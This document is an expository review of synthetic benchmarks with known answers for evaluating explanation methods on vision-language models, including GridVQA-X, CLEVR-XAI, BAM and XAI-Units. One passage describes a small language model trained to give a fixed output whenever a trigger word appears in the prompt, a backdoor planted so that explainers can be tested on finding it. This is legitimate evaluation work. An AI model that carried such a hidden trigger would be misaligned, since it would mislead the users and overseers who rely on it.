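# Synthetic testbeds with known answers for checking explanations of vision-language models

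## What an explanation of a vision-language model claims, and why it is hard to check

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and computes an output from both, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Chat assistants that accept pictures contain such models, and researchers train much smaller ones for experiments. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's answers come out right. Nobody writes down the rule the model uses to reach those answers, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out afterwards. Explanation methods, or explainers, are procedures for doing this. They identify the parts of the image and text, or the combinations of parts, that produced a trained model's output. A synthetic testbed is an artificial task, with drawn scenes and computable answers, for which researchers know the right explanation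 before they run the explainer.

Suppose the question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" and the image contains three red squares, all to the left of a blue circle. One model locates the circle, counts the red squares to its left and answers three. Another model counts every red square in the image and also answers three. If one square is moved to the right of the circle, the first model answers two and the second still answers three. On a dataset where every red square is to the left of the circle, both models score 100%.

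An explanation of the relation-checking model should include the squares, the circle and the words "left of", and show that they work together. An explanation of the counting model should include only the squares and the words "red squares", because the circle and the words "left of" had no effect on the answer. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this example to introduce its testbed. The counting rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that uses only part of the required evidence but gives right answers on a given dataset. It is called the bag-of-words shortcut because a model that follows it treats the question as a collection of attribute words to match against objects, and ignores the relation between the objects.

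### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most explainers produce attributions, which are numbers representing how much each part of the input (a pixel, an image patch or a word) contributed to the output. Overlaid on the image, these numbers form a heatmap. It is better to treat a heatmap as a claim, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) does, than as a picture of the model's attention. The claim is that the bright regions mattered more to the model's decision than the dark ones, and it can be false.

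Jacovi and Goldberg separate two things that people want from an explanation: faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model actually computed, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human. A heatmap of the counting model that lit up the blue circle would be plausible, because a person answering the question would look at the circle, but it would be wrong about what the model computed. *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a 2023 work on explanations in vision-language tasks, cites a definition by Camburu that avoids this confusion by separating how accurately an explanation describes the model from whether its argument for the task is correct.

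An explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

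They conclude from this that measuring faithfulness should involve neither human judgement nor human-provided labels of the right evidence. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This rule applies to every test in this field, and a careless synthetic testbed can break it. A mask around the task-relevant objects labels what the model *should* use, so it tests faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the model does use those objects.

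### Dividing credit, and measuring what cannot be divided

Many attribution methods use a calculation from game theory called the Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The players enter a room one at a time, with every order equally likely, and a player's Shapley value is the average rise in the group's worth when that player enters. In Shapley's example, one player holds a left glove and another a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove for nothing. The second player to enter raises the group's worth by a dollar, and each player is second in half the orders, so each player's value is fifty cents.

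To explain a model, researchers treat the parts of the input as the players. The parts may be pixels and words, or the whole image and the whole text. The worth of a coalition, written v, is the model's output when something neutral replaces every part outside the coalition.

Fifty cents each is also what two players would get if each walked in with fifty cents of their own. The Shapley value does not record the difference, and for a vision-language model the difference is often the thing one wants to know. A simple term does record it:

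v(image, text) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

This is the effect of adding the text when the image is present, minus the effect of adding the text when the image is absent. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its output is the sum of a score for the text alone and a score for the image alone. For such a model the term is always zero, because the scores cancel. If A and B are the scores of the actual image and text, and A₀ and B₀ are the scores of their neutral stand-ins, the term is (A + B) − (A + B₀) − (A₀ + B) + (A₀ + B₀) = 0. Cross-modal interaction, which some authors call synergy, is whatever an additive model cannot express.

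The standard example of pure interaction is exclusive-or. The image and the text each carry one bit, and the output is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the bits differ, and we handle a missing bit by averaging the output over its two possible values. The output is then 0.5 when only one bit is known, the same as when neither is known. The table compares this case with an additive model in which the image and the text each raise the output by 0.25.

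| | v(neither) | v(image) | v(text) | v(image, text) | Shapley value of each input | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The models have identical Shapley values and differ only in the interaction term. This difference depends on what stands in for a missing bit. If a missing bit counts as 0 instead of as an average, the interaction term for an input with image bit 1 and text bit 0 is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, even though the function is still exclusive-or. When both bits are 1, the term is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

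In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (2025), Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues turned the term into InterSHAP, a score for whole models that gives interaction as a percentage of the model's total behaviour. They checked it on artificial data whose answers follow an exclusive-or rule. The score was 99.7% where the answer required both modalities (kinds of input, such as image and text) and 0% where one modality held all the information. Their version halves the pair term, which doesn't affect whether it is zero. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), which applies the score to brain-tumour patients, also halves it. In its worked example, the model's output is 1.05 with both tissue images and gene data, 0.4 with one alone, 0.6 with the other alone, and 0 with neither. The pair term is 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0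 = 0.05, or 0.025 after halving, so the model is close to additive.

Researchers already use such scores as evidence about their models. *InfMasking* (2026) presents a training method for multimodal models and reports that the method raised the mean InterSHAP score from 0.25% to 8.91% on one benchmark and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another. *MSCR* (2026) reports higher scores for its own method in all three settings tested. How much these increases mean depends on whether the score tracks how a model reasons on tasks less clear-cut than exclusive-or.

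The counting model also relies on cross-modal interaction, because it needs the question to identify red squares as the thing to count and the image to count them. Both models should therefore have a large interaction between image and text. The difference is that the circle and the words "left of" take part in the interaction only in the relation-checking model. A single number for the whole image and the whole text does not show which parts interact.

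### Why photographs and annotators do not settle the matter

The obvious check is to compare an explanation with the parts of a photograph that people need to answer the same question. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) collected maps of these parts for about 60,000 question-image pairs. Participants saw a blurred image with a question and its answer, and were asked to sharpen as few regions as possible so that someone else could answer from the result. The study then ranked the pixels of each map by importance and correlated the rankings with those of attention maps from the models of the day. Attention maps show the internal weights that set how strongly each image region feeds into a network's later steps.

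Maps by different people for the same question correlated at 0.623, while the best attention map correlated with the human maps at 0.264. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question in mind reached 0.497. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame reached 0.458. It contains no information about the image, the question or any model, but it beat every attention map because the objects people ask about tend to be in the centre. When Das and colleagues left out the human maps that resembled the blob, the best attention map fell to 0.114 and the question-free program to slightly below zero.

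The 0.264 could mean that the attention maps misdescribed the models, or that the maps were accurate and the models used different regions than people do. We can't tell which from human maps, because they only show which regions people would use.

They do not determine even that uniquely. If a region around a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so is any larger region that includes it. Das and colleagues concede that the smallest *necessary* region is ill-defined, since people still recognise the cat when random pixels are blacked out. Counting questions caused a separate problem in an earlier design that withheld the answer. A participant asked to count the players might sharpen two of the three, answer "two" and stop.

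On natural data, a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Hessel and Lee note that a high-scoring method in an early visual question-answering challenge ignored the image. In their own study of seven image-and-text classification tasks, removing all cross-modal interaction from a model's predictions often reduced accuracy little or not at all, even when the model had ample capacity to combine the two inputs. Belsare and colleagues point out that the object people mark when annotating a photograph may regularly appear with something else, and a model may rely on that instead. An explainer that highlighted the marked object would then score well against the annotations while misidentifying what the model used.

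### Agarwal's case against explaining each modality alone

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, attributes part of the problem to the explainers. Most of them were designed for models with one kind of input, and people apply them to each modality separately. Agarwal's main example is a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. One explainer produces a heatmap over the cloudy part of the lung, and another highlights the word "cough" in the note. A clinician who sees the two side by side will assume that the model weighed both the X-ray and the note. The maps are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with a model that learnt that "cough" goes with pneumonia in the training data and ignored the X-ray.

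The example supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than Agarwal draws from it. If the model ignores the X-ray, changing pixels does not change the output, so a Shapley calculation that treats pixels and words as players in one game gives every pixel a value of zero. The misleading lung heatmap comes from running the explainer on the image alone, or from rescaling each map to its own maximum. One joint attribution would expose this shortcut without an interaction term. Agarwal's conclusion is better supported where both inputs matter, as in the exclusive-or row of the table, because even a perfect division of credit does not show how the inputs combine.

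One of Agarwal's three proposed criteria for multimodal explanations is modality influence, which compares how much the output changes (Δf) with how much the explanation changes (ΔE) when a neutral reference replaces one modality. It requires ΔE ≥ αΔf − β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 0, so that an explainer cannot hide a modality the model depends on. Agarwal also wants the explanation to barely change when removing the image leaves the output unchanged, but the inequality does not ensure this. When Δf = 0, it requires only that ΔE ≥ −β, which every explainer satisfies. Catching an invented dependence would also require an upper bound on ΔE.

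Synergistic faithfulness requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the model receives only the highlighted parts of a modality, and to change markedly when only those parts are removed. However, deleting parts can produce inputs unlike any the model has encountered. Unified stability requires the explanation to change only slightly when either modality undergoes small changes that preserve its meaning.

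An explainer can meet all of these and still misidentify the rule, because they test whether its explanations are consistent with the model's behaviour on altered inputs, not whether they match a known answer. Agarwal therefore also called for synthetic multimodal tasks in which researchers know what each modality contributes. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed research published between January 2020 and early 2024 and found the evaluation of multimodal explanations largely unsystematic.

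### Two models, one architecture, different rules

GridVQA-X, which Agarwal co-authored, responds to that call. A program draws each scene, so the position of every object is known, and derives the answer from a fixed rule. Belsare and colleagues train two models with the same architecture, one on scenes where counting all the red squares gives the wrong answer and one on scenes where it always gives the right answer. They run an explainer on both models and require the two explanations to differ.

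That demand seems to contradict an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much earlier work, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. By that standard, the one explainer that told the two models apart on the image with three red squares on the left would be unfaithful. The conflict disappears if "the same predictions" covers all possible scenes, including those with a red square on the wrong side of the circle. A testbed therefore has to contain scenes on which the models disagree, because that disagreement is the evidence that they follow different rules.

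## Three ways to know the right explanation in advance

A disagreement between two models does not show which rule either one follows. Earlier testbeds used three methods to know a model's rule in advance. Some relied on the assumption that a well-trained model had learned the rule that generated the data. Others used training labels chosen so that one part of the image mattered to the model and another did not. A few used networks with every parameter set by hand instead of trained.

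### Masks from the program behind a question

CLEVR is a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface. Each question comes with a small program, a sequence of basic steps such as "keep the blue objects" or "count". Running the program on the list of objects in a scene gives the answer and shows which objects each step selected. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used those selections to mark the part of the image that an explanation should highlight.

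Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes with 3 to 10 objects each. They rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for each object, to get the exact pixels of each one. For 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask covers only the object the question is about. Another 100,000 questions add counting, comparison and spatial relations, with programs of up to 24 steps. They acknowledge that there is no unique way to define the relevant objects for these questions, and they provide three alternative masks.

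The question about red squares left of a blue circle shows how much the masks can differ. A CLEVR-style program for this question would find the blue objects, keep the circles among them, check that exactly one remains, take everything to its left, keep what is red, keep what is square, and count. The strictest mask contains only objects that a step had to identify uniquely, so it contains only the circle. A wider mask adds the last non-empty set of objects produced before the answer, which is the red squares on the left. The widest mask includes every object that any step returned, so it also covers the other blue objects and everything else to the left of the circle.

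Another program could collect all the red squares first and then discard those on the wrong side. It would always give the same answer, but its widest mask would include red squares to the right of the circle. The mask therefore depends on how somebody wrote the question as a program, even though the program is not part of the network's input.

Arras and colleagues introduced two scores for comparing a heatmap with a mask. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the heatmap's total attribution that lies inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K brightest heatmap pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. They wanted to avoid intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap of heatmap and mask by their combined area, because IoU gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover the whole object, while a network may recognise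 a cube from one corner. A heatmap spread evenly over a quarter of the right object, and nowhere else, has an IoU of 0.25 and an RMA of 1.

The network in Arras and colleagues' experiments received both the image and the question, but the explanation methods held the question fixed and attributed the answer only to pixels. The same scene should still produce different heatmaps for different questions. The researchers argue that this makes question answering a more selective test than ordinary image classification, where a network detects all the important features whatever the class and the heatmaps for different classes can look alike.

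Arras and colleagues' comparison of ten explainers is generous to them. Many explainers give a separate value for each colour channel, and these three values have to be merged into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging them and reported the best result for each explainer on each metric. Someone explaining a model without a mask can't tell which way is best.

### When the model takes another route

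Every CLEVR-XAI scene has the same plain grey background, so Arras and colleagues assume that the relevant information lies on the objects. This is a good reason to count attribution on the background as an error, but it does not show which objects the network uses.

When every red square in a scene is to the left of the circle, a faithful heatmap of the model that counts all red squares highlights the squares and leaves the circle dark. Its RMA against the strictest mask, which contains only the circle, is 0, while a false heatmap with all its attribution on the circle scores 1. Both heatmaps score 1 against the wider mask of circle and squares, so neither mask ranks the faithful heatmap higher.

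Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate two meanings of "ground truth" that this example mixes up. The term can refer to the features responsible for the correct label in the process that generated the data, or to the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. A mask derived from a question's program is ground truth in the first sense, but evaluating faithfulness requires ground truth in the second.

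High accuracy makes it more likely that the two coincide, and some researchers still rely on it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses images of circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, drawn over crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds differ from the training ones. The paper concludes from these precautions and a test accuracy of around 99% that it is reasonable to assume that the regions behind the model's decisions match the drawn shape.

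The precautions support half of that conclusion. Because the backgrounds carry no information about the class, a network that gets 99% right must be using the shape. But it may need only part of the shape, such as a corner of a triangle and a little of its interior. Domeniconi and colleagues measure agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 only if the heatmap is proportional to the mask. An even heatmap over a quarter of the shape scores 0.5, although it might describe the network perfectly. They use this score to judge other evaluation metrics, including ones meant for photographs without masks, so an error in the assumed correct explanation could affect which metrics people choose elsewhere.

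A low score on this kind of testbed is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a poor match with human attention maps. The explainer may be wrong, or the model may use other evidence. Some researchers call this the blame problem, and resolving it requires evidence about the model itself.

### Training on labels that make one region matter

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, obtained such evidence by controlling what the model had to learn. They cut objects of 10 kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into photographs of 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The resulting dataset, which they called BAM, has 1,000 images for each pairing of object and scene, or 100,000 in total. They then trained two networks with the same architecture on these images and varied only the labels, so that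 one learned to name the object and the other the scene.

The researchers deleted either the scene or the object from the test images to check what the networks had learned. With ten classes, random guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

| Accuracy on | Composite image | Object on plain grey | Scene without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

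Because these facts describe the trained networks as well as the data, an explainer should give the object's pixels more attribution for the object network than for the scene network. The model contrast score is the difference between the two average attributions. Yang and Kim chose a difference because an explainer that gave zero attribution to everything would pass a test that required only low attribution on unimportant objects.

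TCAV and Grad-CAM had the highest contrast. TCAV scores a human concept such as "dog" instead of separate pixels. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger features. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals. Its heatmaps hardly changed between networks, and kept outlining the dog whether or not the dog mattered. Yang and Kim relate this to an earlier finding by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that some explainers' heatmaps look identical after random numbers replace the model's learned ones.

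Yang and Kim also tried to vary the dog's importance by degrees. They trained ten more scene networks, the first on images with dogs throughout one scene class, the second throughout two, and so on up to all ten, always including bamboo forest. A dog is a strong clue to the scene when only one class contains dogs, but the clue weakens as more classes do and disappears when all ten do. They report that the more classes had contained dogs, the less accuracy on bamboo forest generally fell when they removed the dog.

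In their results, the effect of removing the dog seems to shrink abruptly rather than gradually as more classes contain dogs. With dogs in one to six classes, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no clear trend. With dogs in seven or more, accuracy never fell by more than 2 points. TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this pattern most closely, which is good evidence that they detect whether a network uses the dog, but weaker evidence that they measure how much the network uses it.

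The explainers ranked differently on other tests. In one, Yang and Kim compared the attribution on a region of the scene network's input with and without an object pasted over it. An explainer passed if it gave the object less attribution than the scenery underneath. Grad-CAM did well again. So did the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, though it had done poorly on contrast between models. In another test, they used optimisation to find dog-like patches that left a network's outputs almost unchanged. Most explainers other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much more attribution in over 80% of images once the patch was there.

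Removing the pasted objects raises the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%, so they are not quite irrelevant to it. An explainer could correctly show this interference with a large negative attribution, but Yang and Kim kept only positive values because they were looking for false claims of importance.

Training can also introduce a misleading cue. In *XAI-Units*, a package of small tests for explainers, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise foreground shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one dataset, every foreground appeared equally often on every background. In the other, some foregrounds were paired with particular backgrounds, so the network could use the texture instead. On convolutional networks, which process images in small neighbourhoods of pixels, three explainers put 94% to 96% of their attribution on the foreground in the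 balanced case, but only 50% to 53% in the unbalanced case.

The balanced figure was only 68% to 71% for vision transformers, which can relate any image patch to any other from the first layer. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because these networks draw more freely on distant patches. The explainers might equally be worse at describing transformers. Blanking out the backgrounds and measuring accuracy, as Yang and Kim did, would help distinguish these explanations.

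A test with text has a similar ambiguity. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model to answer any prompt containing the word "bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character. One version kept its score of about 50% on a school mathematics test, while the other, which was trained more aggressively, fell to 8%. Both always responded correctly to the trigger word. The best explainer, which removes words one at a time, scored a perfect 1.000 for placing attribution on the trigger in the aggressively trained version, but only 0.078 in the other. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, scored lowest on both.

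The explainers may have failed on the gentler version. But other words in the prompt can also raise or lower the probability of the Chinese character without changing the response, and the explainers divide up that probability. Knowing what makes a model give an answer therefore doesn't tell us everything that affects the answer's probability.

### Networks written by hand

The core of XAI-Units avoids training, which removes doubt about what the model computes. For tabular data, Lee and colleagues built small networks that each perform one kind of calculation, and set the weights by hand. They argue that many different models can fit the same data equally well, so attributions derived from the data are trustworthy only when the model is specified too.

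One network represents conflicting evidence. In Lee and colleagues' example, a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug, which cancels the temperature's contribution. They define the correct attribution as the usual effect for the temperature and an equal and opposite effect for the drug. Gradient-based explainers assigned zero to both, because the cancelled part of the network no longer responds to small changes in either input. Their mean squared error was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for an explainer that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

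In another network, an on-off switch sets the weight on a numerical input, as a client's age group might change how much salary counts towards a credit score. If the weight is 1 with the switch off and 3 with it on, a numerical input of 2 with the switch on gives an output of 6. XAI-Units finds the right attributions by first resetting the numerical input to zero, which lowers the output from 6 to 0, and then resetting the switch, which changes nothing. The numerical input therefore gets an attribution of 6 and the switch gets 0.

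The Shapley value averages over both orders of entry. The switch adds nothing if it enters first and raises the output from 2 to 6 if it enters second, so it gets 2 and the number gets 4. XAI-Units counts the difference from its own answer as an error, and the sampling explainer scored 0.073 on this kind of network. Both answers describe the calculation correctly but follow different conventions for dividing credit for an interaction, and even complete knowledge of the network would not show which convention to use. The choice matters for models that take images and text because a question often works like the switch, determining which feature of the image counts, and would get no credit under the XAI-Units convention.

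Where the conventions agree, researchers can use a hand-built network to locate a fault precisely. Lee and colleagues wrote a classifier in which some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. These inputs can't affect the class probabilities, so any attribution to them is a mistake. They tested DeepLIFT, which explains a network's output by comparing its internal activity with its activity on a reference input. The version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied at the wrong stage, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. On trained versions of the classifier, the faulty code had an error of only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the fault.

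The trained versions also give a rough idea of how far a model can depart from the rule behind its data. One network learned a logical AND with a prediction error of only 0.001. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients made no error on the hand-built AND network, but on the trained one their attributions differed from the expected ones by 0.045 and 0.044. Lee and colleagues expected larger errors on trained networks, since these may not match the ground truth. The scores do not separate the networks' contribution to the difference from the explainers'.

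XAI-Units can build a network for any logical formula made of AND, OR and NOT, including exclusive-or, the standard example of pure interaction. But it supplies correct attributions only for plain AND and plain OR, not for exclusive-or, because Lee and colleagues found no suitable neutral input for formulas in general.

### Measuring the truth by removing parts

It is also possible to train a network normally and then measure what each part of the input does. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures from 2023 in which a combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail determines the class. The importance of part j in picture x is

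g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the network's output. On photographs this calculation is unreliable, because cutting out a wing leaves a hole and the network may react to the hole. In FunnyBirds the program redraws the picture with the background where the wing had been. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is nothing unusual to the network.

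Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to black-and-white silhouettes, to sequences of numbers that trace a bird's outline, and to tables. Because they measure importance on the network itself, the network need not be accurate for the measurements to be valid. Their outline classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two types of error) of only 0.63. On silhouettes, no explainer closely matched the measured importances. The best explainers reached 0.38 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect. LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a simple linear model, had the lowest similarity, at 0.293, but was best at separating relevant from irrelevant areas, scoring 0.932 where chance gives 0.5.

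On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and every other method scored between 0.56 and 0.78. The definition of importance largely explains this gap. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower an input by one step on a scale of 100 rather than removing it, and the resulting change in output is almost exactly the gradient times the size of the step. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT instead measure the effect of lowering the input all the way to zero, so they gave different results.

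Removing one part at a time also misses how parts combine. Removing either of Shapley's two gloves loses a dollar, and so does removing either of two unrelated objects worth a dollar each. The two cases differ only in the loss from removing both parts, which is one dollar for the gloves and two for the objects. Adding the two single losses and subtracting the loss from removing both gives the interaction term, which is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the gloves and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the objects. A testbed for cross-modal interaction would also need to measure the loss from removing both the image and the text.

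### What was missing for image and text together

| Source of certainty | What it establishes about the model | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule behind the data | Nothing directly, though high accuracy makes the intended rule likelier | Rendered scenes | One model; the renderer supplies the masks |
| Choice of training labels, with regions removed as a check | Which regions its accuracy depends on | Composites of real photographs | Several full-size models |
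| Removal of parts from each input | The effect of each part alone on the output | Drawn birds, silhouettes, tables | Data with removable parts; one extra run per part |
| Hand-written weights | The entire calculation | Very small networks on tables | A new design for each behaviour; little computing |

Tests in which the right explanation is more certain are mostly less realistic, and how much this matters depends on whether results carry over from simple tests to harder ones. Yang and Kim argue that an explainer that fails an easy test will probably fail a hard one, though passing the easy test guarantees nothing. The network with conflicting evidence is a counterexample to the first claim, because building it by hand produced an unusually hard case. DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.061 on trained ones, perhaps, as Lee and colleagues suggest, because training spreads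 the cancellation over many units. Failure on a hand-built network shows that an explainer can go wrong in a particular way, but not how often it will on networks that people train.

None of these designs specifies which words should combine with which objects. CLEVR-XAI comes closest because its network needs both the image and the question, but its masks cover only the image. In BAM, the choice of labels serves as the question, and each network can answer only one. XAI-Units has image tests and text tests but none that combines the two. In principle, the same training method could produce classifiers that rely on the image, the text or both.

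Belsare and colleagues present GridVQA-X as the first diagnostic framework designed specifically to evaluate cross-modal explanations. Their supporting table compares it with CLEVR-XAI, OpenXAI (a benchmark for explainers on tabular data) and LATEC (a benchmark of explainers and evaluation metrics) on four criteria: whether the benchmark is multimodal, whether its explanations are unique, whether one can identify how the model reached its answer, and whether the environment is controlled. In the table, GridVQA-X meets all four criteria, CLEVR-XAI and OpenXAI meet only the one for a controlled environment, and LATEC meets none.

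Some of the marks against CLEVR-XAI are debatable. The table lists it as not multimodal, while the accompanying text calls it a vision-language benchmark. Both descriptions have some basis, since the network takes an image and a question as input but the explanations cover only the image. The mark for non-unique explanations is fair for the complex questions, which have three masks, but not for the simple ones, which have a single target object. The criticism that CLEVR-XAI doesn't identify how the model reached its answer is correct.

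A more important problem is that Belsare and colleagues do not compare GridVQA-X with BAM or XAI-Units. In 2019, BAM trained two networks with the same architecture to rely on different evidence, and checked the result by deleting that evidence. XAI-Units gives more certainty about what its networks rely on, because they are hand-built. Wenderoth and colleagues had also tested a cross-modal score on exclusive-or data with known answers, but to check their own method, not to provide a benchmark for others. GridVQA-X differs from these designs less than the table suggests. Unlike them, it pairs two image-and-text models that both need the picture and the question but differ in whether they use the relation between objects.

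The proof that its explanations are unique also does not show that a model follows the task's rule. Belsare and colleagues argue that changing an object that is neither counted nor used as a reference point leaves the correct answer unchanged, so any explainer that highlights a decoy among these objects is unfaithful. This argument applies to a model only if the model follows the question's logic, and they themselves expect a faithful explainer to highlight decoys when it explains the shortcut model. Evidence of which rule a model follows has to come from how it behaves on scenes where the shortcut fails.

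## Generating scenes, questions and ground-truth masks

A program has to control where every object goes to produce scenes on which the two models disagree. Belsare and colleagues reduce each object to three independent features (colour, shape and position) and place the objects on a square grid. CLEVR scenes also vary in size, material and lighting, and their objects can partly hide one another. Arras and colleagues consider this crowding an advantage because it makes shapes harder for a network to recognise from the empty space around them. On the grid, each object has its own cell, so it is always clear whether one object is left of another.

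Each question divides the objects into targets, which the model has to find or count, anchors, which are the reference objects that locate the targets, and distractors, which are all the other objects. In "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?", the circle is the anchor and the red squares to its left are the targets. A red square to its right is an adversarial distractor, because it has the targets' attributes but violates the spatial relation.

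### The four settings

Four settings describe every scene and question: depth, question type, form and density.

A question's depth is its number of anchors, from 1 to 3. A question about objects "left of the blue circle" has depth 1, and adding "and above the green triangle" makes it depth 2. All the relations apply to the same target, so depth measures how many conditions the target has to meet at once, and a model can check them in any order. Belsare and colleagues call the deeper questions multi-hop, although that term suggests a chain where each step needs the result of the one before.

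The question type determines which attributes identify the objects and whether there is a spatial relation. The examples in the table come from Belsare and colleagues.

| Type | Example | What it isolates | Depths in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-only | "Is there any red circle?" | Whether the explainer can find objects at all, before spatial relations come in | 1 |
| Shape-only | "Is there any circle that is left of pentagon?" | Direction, without help from colour | 1–2 |
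| Colour-only | "Is there any red object that is left of blue object?" | Direction, without help from shape | 1–2 |
| Mixed | "Is there any red circle that is left of blue pentagon?" | Combining colour, shape and direction | 1–3 |
| Comparison | "Are there more red circles than blue pentagons?" | Counting two groups and comparing the totals | 1–3 |

The attribute-only and comparison examples contain no spatial relation. Matching attribute words to objects is the correct rule for these questions, so a model that ignores relations should do as well as one that checks them. Only the shape-only, colour-only and mixed questions can distinguish the two models. The two non-spatial types also fit the definition of depth badly, because neither example has an anchor, yet attribute-only questions count as depth 1 and comparison questions go up to depth 3.

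A question's form is either counting ("How many red squares are...") or existence ("Is there any red square..."). Belsare and colleagues vary the form so that explanations reflect reasoning about the scene rather than the opening words of the question. They classify comparison questions as counting questions, although the answer is yes or no.

Density, either 0.3 or 0.7, controls how many objects are on the grid. Sparse scenes test whether an explainer locates the right objects, and dense scenes test whether it still does so among many distractors. Belsare and colleagues give the grid size only as S × S, with no value for S. The answers to their counting questions run from 1 to 17, which would fit a 5×5 grid if density is the share of filled cells, since 70% of 25 is 17.5. Their results cover 38 of the 60 possible combinations of the four settings.

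### Valid regions and placement

The generator starts from a question template and draws the colours, shapes and directions at random. It then places the anchors, the targets and finally enough distractors to reach the required density. Each object's role is therefore known from the start, whereas Arras and colleagues had to work out the roles afterwards by running each question's program on a finished scene.

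To place the targets, the program needs the valid region of each anchor, which is the set of all cells that satisfy the relation to that anchor. For "left of", it is every cell with a strictly smaller column number than the anchor's, whatever the row. A target has to satisfy all the relations, so it must lie where the valid regions overlap. For a question of depth D:

V_target = V₁ ∩ V₂ ∩ … ∩ V_D

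The program places the anchors one at a time, and each new anchor must leave at least one free cell in the overlap. For example, if a question concerns objects left of a circle and right of a triangle, and the circle is in column 4, the triangle must be in column 1 or 2 to leave a column between them. The program also keeps a minimum distance between objects that stand in a directional relation, to avoid borderline cases.

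### A scene worked through

The following 5×5 scene goes with the question "How many red squares are left of the blue circle and above the green triangle?" Cells are written as (column, row), counting from the top left.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | red square | | | | |
| **Row 2** | | | yellow pentagon | | red square |
| **Row 3** | | red square | | | |
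| **Row 4** | | | | | green triangle |
| **Row 5** | | red square | | blue circle | |

The circle is at (4,5), so its valid region is columns 1 to 3, which is 15 cells. The triangle is at (5,4), so its valid region is rows 1 to 3, another 15 cells. The overlap is the block of nine cells in the top left corner.

| Object | Cell | Left of the circle? | Above the triangle? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
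| Red square | (1,1) | yes | yes | target |
| Red square | (2,3) | yes | yes | target |
| Red square | (5,2) | no | yes | adversarial distractor |
| Red square | (2,5) | yes | no | adversarial distractor |
| Yellow pentagon | (3,2) | yes | yes | distractor |
| Blue circle | (4,5) | – | – | anchor |
| Green triangle | (5,4) | – | – | anchor |

The answer is 2. The red squares at (5,2) and (2,5) ensure that a model that ignores one of the anchors gets the wrong count. The pentagon is inside the overlap but has the wrong colour and shape.

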